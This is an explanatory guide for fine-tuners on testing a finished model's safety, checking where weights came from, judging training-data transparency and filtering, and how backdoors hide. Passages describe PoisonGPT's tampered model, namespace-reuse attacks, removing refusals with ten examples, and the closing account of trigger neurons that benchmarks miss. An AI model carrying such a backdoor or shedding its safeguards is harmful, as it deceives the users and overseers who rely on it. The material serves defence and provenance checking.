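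### Testing the finished model

Nobody can reliably predict a fine-tuned model's score from the base model's score, so fine-tuners need to run the benchmark again on the finished model. They should also run it on the base model themselves instead of relying on a published figure, because the publisher may have used a different judge, system prompt or temperature. Both runs need the same prompts, judge, software and sampling settings, and each model needs its correct chat template.

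Repeating each benchmark run a few times shows how much the score varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues recommend this for any claim that one model is safer than another. They also recommend testing at the settings users can choose, since higher temperatures made their fine-tuned Llama models somewhat more harmful on average. Training the model again with another seed would be even better, but a hobbyist who rents a graphics card may not want to pay for a second training run.

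The fine-tuner can then read the answers to the prompts on which the two models differ. This takes far less time than reading every answer, and often shows whether the model has become more likely to give harmful answers, has started producing nonsense, or is giving answers that the judge scores wrongly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. A sharp rise may mean the answers are incoherent. For a model that only gives one-letter answers, they suggest rewriting the harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions.

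Testing a model locally avoids the risk that a provider will mistake benchmark prompts for misuse. When Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on a fine-tuned OpenAI model, OpenAI warned them that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions. They had to leave out ten of the 440 prompts.

If the finished model is much less safe, the fine-tuner can try an earlier saved version, other training examples or a different base model. They can also use SafeLoRA, which compares the weights of a chat model with those of its pre-trained-only version to estimate which changes produced the safe behaviour, then alters parts of the LoRA that conflict with those changes. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, SafeLoRA usually lowered the unsafe rate but sometimes reduced accuracy considerably. On the mathematics task, the most accurate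 SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe rate of 3.2%, against 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the science questions with reasoning, the equivalent version was less accurate and less safe than the ordinary LoRA version.

A model that scores well both before and after fine-tuning can still have a backdoor. A fine-tuner who downloaded an altered copy of a base model under a familiar name can measure what their own training changed, but not what the previous person changed unless they also test the original release.

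## Checking where the weights came from

A model's page on a hub gives clues to its origin, including the publisher's name, the model card, the listed parent model and the change history. The publisher supplies most of this information. A fine-tuner can also scan the files for malware, verify their checksum or signature, or compare the weights with those of the supposed parent.

### The publisher's name

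A model's address on Hugging Face contains the model's name and the name of the account that holds the files, but anyone can open an account under a name that is free. Organisations can verify their accounts by showing that they control a particular web domain. In August 2022, when the site had about 63,000 models, Jiang and colleagues found that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so. González, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, counted 2,929,425 models in a May 2026 update, so the share of verified organisations may be quite different now. A missing verification badge is no reason for suspicion when so few organisations are verified.

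A badge doesn't show who within an organisation uploaded a model. Jiang and colleagues noted that any member with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned. One stolen password could therefore be enough to replace a well-known model under its real name.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily an altered model can pass as the original. For a demonstration called *PoisonGPT*, it edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so the score would not have alerted someone who misread the name.

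Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still used the address, and people following old tutorials, would then download the new owner's files. Unit 42 demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still listed models from deleted accounts.

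The fake OpenAI release that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 came from an account called Open-OSS, which sounded plausible enough. Fine-tuners can avoid most impostor accounts by following a link from the developer's own website instead of searching Hugging Face.

### The model card and the declared parent

Many models have no model card. González and colleagues found that 31% of the 1,533,973 models on Hugging Face in March 2025 lacked one. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found valid cards for 253,561 (47%) of the 543,949 models it had collected about a year earlier. Some of the newer cards may be automatically generated, so the higher share of models with cards in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that publishers had become more careful. Even the ninth most downloaded model in Jiang and colleagues' data, a version of SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month,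 had no card.

A detailed card may also describe a different model. González and colleagues compared the wording of cards for models related to software engineering and treated those with a similarity of at least 0.99 (out of 1) as duplicates. Only 52% of the models had a distinct card. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 290 near-duplicates, and an image model called newdream-sdxl-20 had 715. Some of these cards belonged to variants of the same model, and others to re-uploads whose publishers had hardly changed the text. A copied card describes the original model, but whoever copied it may have altered the weights.

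The card can name the model's parent in a field called "base_model", which Hugging Face introduced in November 2023. Publishers fill it in themselves, so it shows only what they claim to have used. Even an accurate entry usually names only the immediate parent. To trace a model further, the fine-tuner has to open the parent's card, then the grandparent's, and so on. This fails if anyone along the way left the field blank or deleted the model.

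Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone in such a chain could add harmful behaviour, and that a long chain makes it hard to tell who is accountable for it.

### Why cards have gaps

Publishers leave information out of model cards for many reasons, most of them not malicious. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models on open platforms. Three worked only independently, and five others combined independent work with a job in industry or academia.

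Some developers left out details on purpose. One had trained his model on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble if he distributed it. Developers in this position might publish a dataset's size but withhold its contents. Others worked for companies that regarded their data as a competitive advantage. One developer left out his model's limitations because he saw no reason to advertise them.

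Other gaps exist because nobody measured the missing information. A developer of storytelling models left benchmark scores off his model card because he knew of no good benchmark for storytelling and thought mathematics scores were irrelevant. Another developer considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document because they depend on culture and context. Developers tended to report whatever was easy to quantify. The most thorough risk sections came from teams with organisational support, and an ethics team had helped write one of them.

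Developers also disagreed about who should check a model. One thought he didn't need to report bias because his training dataset was public and other people were probably examining it. Another put a note on the model card asking users to test the model again for their own purposes. So a base model's publisher may expect fine-tuners to check it, while fine-tuners assume the publisher already has.

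A few developers doubted that anybody read the longer cards. Two who had written sections on ethical considerations said they got little or no response to them. The storytelling developer said users often skipped his documentation and asked him about the model directly, on channels such as Discord. Fine-tuners can also ask a developer why a section is blank. The answer may show whether the reason was legal caution, commercial secrecy or neglect.

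### The commit history

A model's Git history lists every change, or commit, with a date, a name and a short message. It can show, for instance, that someone replaced the weights a month after release, when the first users had already tested the originals. But it begins when the files arrive on the hub, so it doesn't record the training. It is also usually short. Among the models with valid cards in Liu and colleagues' collection, the median model had one contributor and four commits.

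Git records whatever name a contributor has entered on their own computer. Jiang and colleagues warned that an attacker could make changes under a maintainer's name or edit the history to hide them. Contributors can prevent impersonation by signing their commits with a cryptographic key. In August 2022, 132 of the 63,182 repositories (0.21%) had signed commits, and only two verified organisations had used them.

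Each commit also has a hash, a long code that identifies one version of the repository. A fine-tuner who records the hash can later request that version instead of the latest one. This also protects against reused account names, since a stranger who takes over the name can't produce different files with the same hash.

### File formats and malware scans

A safetensors file can't run hidden code when it loads, but it can still hold an edited or backdoored model. Researchers have also hidden pieces of malware inside a model's weights, and Jiang and colleagues call such a model an "EvilModel". Opening the safetensors file alone doesn't activate the malware, because a separate program has to extract and assemble the pieces first.

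The format protects only the file that uses it. The same repository may contain Python scripts, and some unusual models won't run without them. Loading software normally won't run such code until the user approves it. A cautious fine-tuner refuses, or reads the scripts and runs them on a machine with no passwords or private files.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware. At the time of Jiang and colleagues' study, it used ClamAV, which had not flagged any models. That was weak evidence that the site was clean, since ClamAV is a general antivirus program not designed to detect attacks on AI models. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code, mostly in files that used Python's pickle format.

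Hugging Face has since added a tool that lists the functions a pickle file would call, along with scans by outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned about 1.4 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious files in about 51,700 models. Many of these files were probably harmless, since "suspicious" is a broad category. Scanners miss some attacks. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models containing malicious pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged as unsafe.

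A clean result means that the scanner found no code it recognised as dangerous. These scanners don't prompt the model or examine what it learned. The edited GPT-J would have passed, because the false fact about the moon landing was stored as ordinary weights.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. Two files with the same code can be treated as identical, but a match doesn't show that either file is safe.

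Checksums are most useful to someone who gets a model from an intermediary. If a community account offers what it says is an unmodified copy of a Meta model, the fine-tuner can compare its checksums with those on Meta's own page. A match proves that the intermediary changed nothing in those files. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because checksums also change when the same numbers are saved in another format or split into a different number of files, and they always change when the model is quantised. After a mismatch, the fine-tuner can load both copies and compare the weights table by table.

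The checksum has to come from somewhere the file's supplier doesn't control. A checksum shown beside the download link can reveal a damaged download. But an intruder who broke into the publisher's account and replaced the weights would also replace the checksum, so the two would still match.

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a checksum for every file and signs the list of checksums with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those files. An intruder who controls the model's hub page but not the private key can't produce a valid signature for altered weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models in this way. The chip company NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year.

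The fine-tuner still has to know whose signature to expect, since an impostor can sign a model with their own key. Changing the files also invalidates the signature, so anyone who quantises or fine-tunes a model has to sign the new version themselves. A model four versions removed from the original therefore needs a valid signature at each step, and most hobbyists have never signed anything. Even if every version were signed, the signatures would only show who approved each one, and a publisher can sign weights that contain a backdoor.

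### Testing lineage from the weights

If the card names no parent, or names one that seems wrong, the weights can provide evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models have a common origin. Its null hypothesis, the claim to be rejected, is that the two models began training from independent sets of random numbers.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculations inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Nothing leads two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. But a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's units in their original order, and ordinary training doesn't rearrange them.

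In the simplest version, the tester makes T copies of one model with the units shuffled and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. If the models are unrelated, the original order should do no better than a random one. If k shuffled copies match at least as well as the original, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If none of the 99 copies matches as well as the original, p is 0.01, which means two unrelated models would produce a result that extreme about once in 100 tests.

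A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and calculates a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of a unit and its partner. In a fine-tuned model, nearly every unit pairs with the one in the same position, so nearly all the differences are zero and r is close to 1. In unrelated models, r is close to 0. The test converts r into a p-value and combines the results from all layers.

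Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models was Llemma, which its makers built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data, starting from different random numbers, and the test did not flag them as related. Valid p-values also let the tester choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Related models give such tiny p-values that even a very strict threshold misses almost none of them.

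However, someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test, which feeds text through both models and compares how their units respond. It works even when the models have different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build Llama 3.2 3B. The second test has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results looked like ordinary p-values for 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for all the related pairs.

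Neither test shows which model came first. Two fine-tunes of the same parent count as related, although neither derives from the other. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as independent, even if it has picked up some of that model's habits. These tests are most useful for exposing false claims about a model's parent. If a model card names Llama 3.1 8B as the parent and the weights show no relation to it, the card is probably wrong or someone has disguised the weights.

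### Testing lineage from the answers

Some models are available only through an API, so testers can't examine their weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the models' outputs instead. Testers give the suspected parent and the possible child the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree often, so testers compare the child with a set of control models too. The test reports a parent only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does, at an overall significance level of 5%.

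Suppose that the suspected parent and the child agree on 52% of 1,000 prompts, and that the closest of ten controls agrees on 45%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48/1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 7-point gap is about 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. This is below 0.005 (0.05/10), the strictest threshold with ten controls, so the test would report a parent.

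The researchers tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups. The table shows precision, the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall, the share of true parents that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
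| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts raised recall but slightly lowered precision, because the test began to detect similarities between models with no common parent. Two medical models trained on similar texts, for example, may give similar answers. The 5% significance level accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so it doesn't account for these mistakes or for poor controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the group of larger models and below 10% in the other group.

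These figures come from searches in which the tester had no particular parent in mind. When Nikolić and colleagues tested one named candidate, as a fine-tuner checking a model card would, precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the card names the right parent, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the test misses at least a tenth of true parents.

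A model's answers are generally less reliable evidence of its origin than its weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the output of some unrelated models was closer to Llama 2's than was the output of CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2 for programming. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was disguising the derived model's answers. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method, makes the same assumption. It needs token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspected derivative. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they require a lot of computation and data from the original developer, such as the order of the training documents.

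All these studies used language models, so their error rates may not apply to derivatives of Stable Diffusion.

### A merge with four parents

Consider a merge of four models, A, B, C and D, which are all fine-tunes of the same original release. The maker combines them in these proportions:

W = 0.4A + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.1D

Suppose a merged model's card lists its parents as A, B and C but omits D, a private fine-tune that a friend sent the maker over Discord. The maker may have forgotten to mention D or preferred not to. The model can still come from a genuine publisher account, use safetensors, pass a malware scan, and have a valid checksum and signature, because none of these checks can reveal a missing parent.

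Zhu and colleagues' test should find that the merge is related to A, B and C, which is consistent with the model card. But the test should also find that it is related to every other fine-tune of the same release, so the test can't identify D among thousands of candidates.

*modelDNA* (2026) describes a method designed for merged models. It samples the weights, taking about 500,000 from a model with 7 billion, and uses least squares to find the mixture of known parent models that fits them best. If a model was merged from four parents in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and all four are in the method's database, the fit should give shares close to those.

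Fitting only A, B and C gives a misleading result. D has most of its numbers in common with the other three because they all come from the same release, and the fit accounts for that common part by giving A, B and C larger shares. If the four fine-tunes changed the release by equal amounts and in unrelated directions, A, B and C come out at about 43%, 33% and 23%. These add up to 100% before rounding, so the card wrongly appears complete.

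The only sign of parent model D is the part of the weights that the fit can't explain, which in this example is about a fifth as large as the total difference between the merge and the original release. This remainder doesn't prove that there was another parent, because further fine-tuning after the merge also leaves one, as do some popular merging methods that randomly discard part of each parent's changes. D also can't be in any database if its maker never published it.

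The best evidence of where a merged model's weights came from is its recipe, meaning the parent models, their proportions and the merge settings. A fine-tuner can ask the maker for the configuration file, download the exact versions of the listed parents and rebuild the merge, often on an ordinary computer. If the result matches the published weights except for rounding, the recipe is complete. If it doesn't, the maker has left something out, and the fine-tuner can ask what it was or choose another model.

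## Training data the fine-tuner cannot inspect

Rebuilding a merge can confirm which models went into it. But each of those models derives from an original release, and a fine-tuner can rarely see the huge collection of text or pictures used to train it. Most publishers release only the weights, although 96% of the company developers Gao and colleagues surveyed thought it important to check the content of pre-training data.

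The weights are a poor substitute for the data. Training adjusts them a little after each batch of examples, and with the simplest method the finished weights are

W = W₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here W₀ is the random starting point, g₁ to g_T are the adjustments calculated from each of the T batches, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The file contains only the total, so nobody can work back from the weights to the separate batches.

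The weights are also far too small to hold all the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times less. The model keeps general patterns and a few memorised passages, so nobody can recover most of the individual documents from it.

### Three levels of openness

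Many developers publish a model's weights but say very little about its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4. Some of Kang and colleagues' interviewees started from Stable Diffusion XL, and Stability AI's report on that model mentions only an internal dataset. The student who wanted pictures of hanbok saw that the model drew them badly but had no way to look up how many pictures of hanbok it had trained on.

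Other developers add a description of the data. In its card for Stable Diffusion 2, which survives in a copy on Hugging Face, Stability AI names the dataset and explains how it filtered the data. Readers can't check the description unless they can get the data too.

A few developers release the data itself, or enough information to reconstruct it. Anyone can then search it for a name, a subject or a website. The early versions of Stable Diffusion came close to this level of openness because their developers trained them on a public dataset, LAION-5B, in which outsiders eventually found illegal images.

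### How LAION-5B was built

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption, but does not contain the pictures. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe how they made it in *LAION-5B* (2022).

They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind users. Roughly 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures. The team discarded any with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, to check whether each caption fitted its picture. If a is the list for the picture and b the list for the caption, the score is the cosine similarity:

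similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, about 90% of the original 50 billion. No person could have looked through the rest, which would take about 185 years at one picture per second.

The CLIP score measures how well a caption matches its picture, so a harmful picture with an accurate caption passes. The team used other automatic filters to remove illegal material. They kept pictures that were offensive but legal, and scored how likely each was to be pornographic so that users could decide for themselves. They warned that the filters were far from perfect and strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

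Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on the English part of LAION-5B and two smaller selections from that dataset, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that a program had rated as attractive. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face, the training data includes adult material, and the model is unfit for use in products without additional safety measures.

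For version 2, Stability AI removed every picture with a pornography score above 0.1. Microsoft's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, another copy of the developer's description, shows that Stability AI raised this limit to 0.98 for part of version 2.1's later training, which let many more pictures through. A fine-tuner who knew only that version 2's data had been filtered could easily miss the change.

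### The Stanford investigation

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He compared exact fingerprints of the files with those of known illegal images, and used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints still match after small changes to a picture. He then used automatic classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find further candidates, which outside organisations checked.

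The researchers did not view the material. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the researchers found more than 3,000 suspected images, and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, about a third.

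That is about one link in 5.8 million. A fine-tuner who sampled 10,000 pictures at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of including even one. The investigators succeeded because they had access to databases of known material, which child-protection organisations don't share with the public.

The comparison also required a public dataset. Outsiders can't run it on a private collection, so the lack of a similar report about Stable Diffusion XL's data is hardly evidence that the data is clean. Even though this dataset was public, the report came more than a year after its release. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, an essay about LAION-5B, says that few people have spent time looking at what such datasets contain.

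### The cleaned dataset and the older models

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as the report appeared and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. One edition also leaves out about 65 million pairs with suspicious keywords and very high pornography scores, and a stricter edition leaves out about 176 million.

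LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links no longer work, and it argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. But the count covers only material that LAION's partners already knew about. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that Thiel had evaluated only part of the dataset, so he may have missed some. A link that was dead in 2024 may also have worked in 2022, when developers downloaded their training pictures, so dead links are less reassuring for models than for the dataset.

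Cleaning LAION's list does not change a model already trained on the old version. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but told the Associated Press that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* reports that he had recommended that people stop distributing generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

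Runway, the company that hosted version 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it the day before LAION's announcement. It described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Other users had copies, and one on Hugging Face is labeled as a mirror of the withdrawn original with no connection to Runway. *Deepfakes on Demand* (May 2025) reported over 3 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, presumably of copies.

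Many users did not want a more heavily filtered model. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder said the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery, but parts of the community criticised the decision. Hobbyists also had a practical reason to stay with version 1.5, because add-ons made for it do not work with version 2.

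If an image model lists no parent, a fine-tuner can still tell which of these families it belongs to by checking the layers that connect the text to the picture. These layers take lists of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1,024 in version 2 and 2,048 in Stable Diffusion XL. A merge with the 768-number layout almost certainly descends from version 1, and therefore from LAION-5B, even if its card doesn't say so and it was later fine-tuned on clean pictures.

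### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) covers 13 companies and 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

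Some of the fall in the average score reflects changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. The low scores for training data matter more to a fine-tuner than the trend in the average.

Developers of open models scored above average as a group, but "open" mostly means open weights. A company can also gain points by disclosing how people use its models while revealing little about its training data. A company's answers on data are therefore more useful to fine-tuners than its total score.

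The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model under an open-source licence. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. In it, providers name the largest public datasets they used and state whether they also used licensed material, users' data or text generated by other models. They also describe how they removed illegal content and respected copyright opt-outs.

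For web data they collected themselves, providers use the template to list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers give the size of the text data only as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Someone building a health assistant could use such a list to check whether a model was trained on a particular medical site, if the site was large enough to be listed. The list would not show which pages the provider collected or how many passed its filters. A small forum full of abuse might not be listed, since nine in ten domains fall below the cut-off.

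The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open language model from September 2025, published a summary using this template. It is unusually useful because much of the data comes from named public collections, such as the multilingual web dataset FineWeb-2, which a fine-tuner can look up and read. For data from a private crawl, a fine-tuner would get only a list of websites.

Many popular base models have no training data summary yet. Providers have had to publish one for new models since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models they released earlier. The later deadline applies to Stable Diffusion XL and the Llama 3 models, if they count as general-purpose models under the Act. A summary for an original release also does not cover data that a hobbyist added to a derivative.

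### Inferring the data from the model

If the data is private, a fine-tuner can look for traces of it in the model's output. One method is to prompt the model with the start of a text and see whether it continues word for word. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this by calculating the probability that a model would reproduce a passage exactly:

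P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For a model to produce a 50-token passage correctly at least half the time, the probabilities it gives to each correct next token must average about 98.6%, which is very unlikely unless it has memorised the passage. Llama 3.1 70B passed this test for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers also found that the models had not memorised most of the books tested.

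If a model can continue a passage from a book exactly and at length, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, though it may have come from quotations on websites rather than from the book itself. If the model can't continue the passage, that is very weak evidence that the passage was absent.

Image models memorise less. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. Among the resulting 175 million images, they found close copies of only about 100 originals. In the model card for version 1.5, the developers also warn of memorised pictures and attribute them to duplicates they had not removed.

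The researchers could find these copies because they had LAION's list of links and captions. A fine-tuner with a closed model would not know which captions to try or which originals to compare with the output. Even with the list, the method missed nearly all the training pictures.

Membership tests try to detect texts that a model has seen but can't recite. The simplest uses the model's average error on a text x with n tokens:

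L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

A low value means the model predicts the text easily, possibly because the text was in its training data. But ordinary text is also easy to predict, so a cliché can score lower than an unusual passage from the training data.

Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could check the answers. For most kinds of text and model sizes, the methods barely did better than guessing. The researchers suggest this is because the models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and because texts inside and outside the data often overlap. Some earlier tests had succeeded because the texts from outside the data were newer, so the two groups could be separated by date.

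Suppose a test flags 60% of texts that were in a model's training data and 40% of texts that were not. If a fine-tuner tries 100 documents, ten of which were in the data, the test will flag six of the ten and 36 of the other 90. Only one flag in seven will be correct. These rates are invented, but real tests on large language models often perform about this badly, so a fine-tuner can't use them to rule out private records or copyrighted work in the training data.

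### Choosing a model with open data

Fine-tuners can avoid much of this guesswork by starting from a model whose training data is public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. It published the pre-training text, the conversations it used for chat training, the code and intermediate versions of the weights.

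Ai2 also runs OlmoTrace, a tool that finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. If an Olmo model produces a stranger's home address, the tool may show which document contained it. But it finds only exact matches, and no single match would reveal a prejudice that a model learned from thousands of differently worded pages.

Searching the data directly is better for a planned check. Someone making a homework helper could search for websites they distrust or count the documents that contain certain slurs. The full text runs to trillions of tokens and takes a lot of storage and time to search, so most hobbyists would use a sample or someone else's index. A sample can easily miss rare problems, as a short list of prompts can.

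Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the code for preparing the data. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the opt-out. They also skipped some tokens when calculating the training error, to make the model less likely to memorise long passages. These measures and the published code help a fine-tuner worried about copyright considerably more than a general promise on a model card would.

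Models with open training data are usually somewhat less capable. In Ai2's own comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 performed slightly worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, although Ai2 used about one sixth as many training tokens. Open-data models trail the biggest open-weight releases by more. But few hobbyists can train those releases on their own machines, so for them the fairer comparison is with other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

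Olmo 3 and Apertus also handle only text. People who fine-tune image models have fewer choices. The CommonCanvas models, from 2023, were trained on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, and people rated the largest one about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. Someone used to newer image models would probably find it much worse.

### Removing data before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) showed that carefully filtering training data can have a lasting effect on a base model. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to check many of those more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

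The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biological-threat text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times longer than models protected only by later safety training.

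A hobbyist who trains a filtered model on 10 million tokens of recipes or dialogue is very unlikely to restore knowledge that did not return after 300 million tokens of training meant to bring it back. Refusals are much easier to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of them by fine-tuning on ten examples.

The filtered models could still use the missing information if a prompt contained it, so connecting them to a search engine would reduce the protection. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

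Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien and other members of the *Deep Ignorance* team, reviewed this and later work in 2026. They conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, or some narrower scientific topics. A model needs specialised texts to learn laboratory methods, but it can learn to be rude from almost any large collection of human writing.

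They also cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, in which filtering was ineffective. They could not easily compare it with the more successful attempts, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a 2026 study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, which found that removing pictures of children from a text-to-image model's training data gives only limited protection against the model generating abuse images, and that people can get around the filtering.

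A developer's claim to have "filtered harmful content" is of little use to a fine-tuner by itself. The fine-tuner needs to know which subjects the developer removed, how much data was removed, and whether anyone tried to train the knowledge back in. Removing an entire subject works because nobody has to recognise each bad document. But the same filter could miss harmful material disguised as ordinary text.

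## Hidden behaviour in the weights and the tests for it

An attacker can use such disguised text to plant a backdoor during training. An attacker who has the finished weights can instead add one by training the model further or by editing a few of the weights. Either way, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

A model can do this because some of its parts respond only to particular inputs. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, h, to the next layer, and small units called neurons add to that list along the way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's contribution as a fixed list of numbers, v, multiplied by a(x), the strength of the neuron's response to the text x:

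h′ = h + a(x)v

If a(x) is zero for every ordinary prompt, the model answers those prompts as it would without the neuron, so a benchmark made of ordinary prompts can't reveal it. When the trigger appears, a(x) becomes large and pushes the model towards the output the attacker chose. A backdoor trained into a model usually involves many neurons but works the same way.

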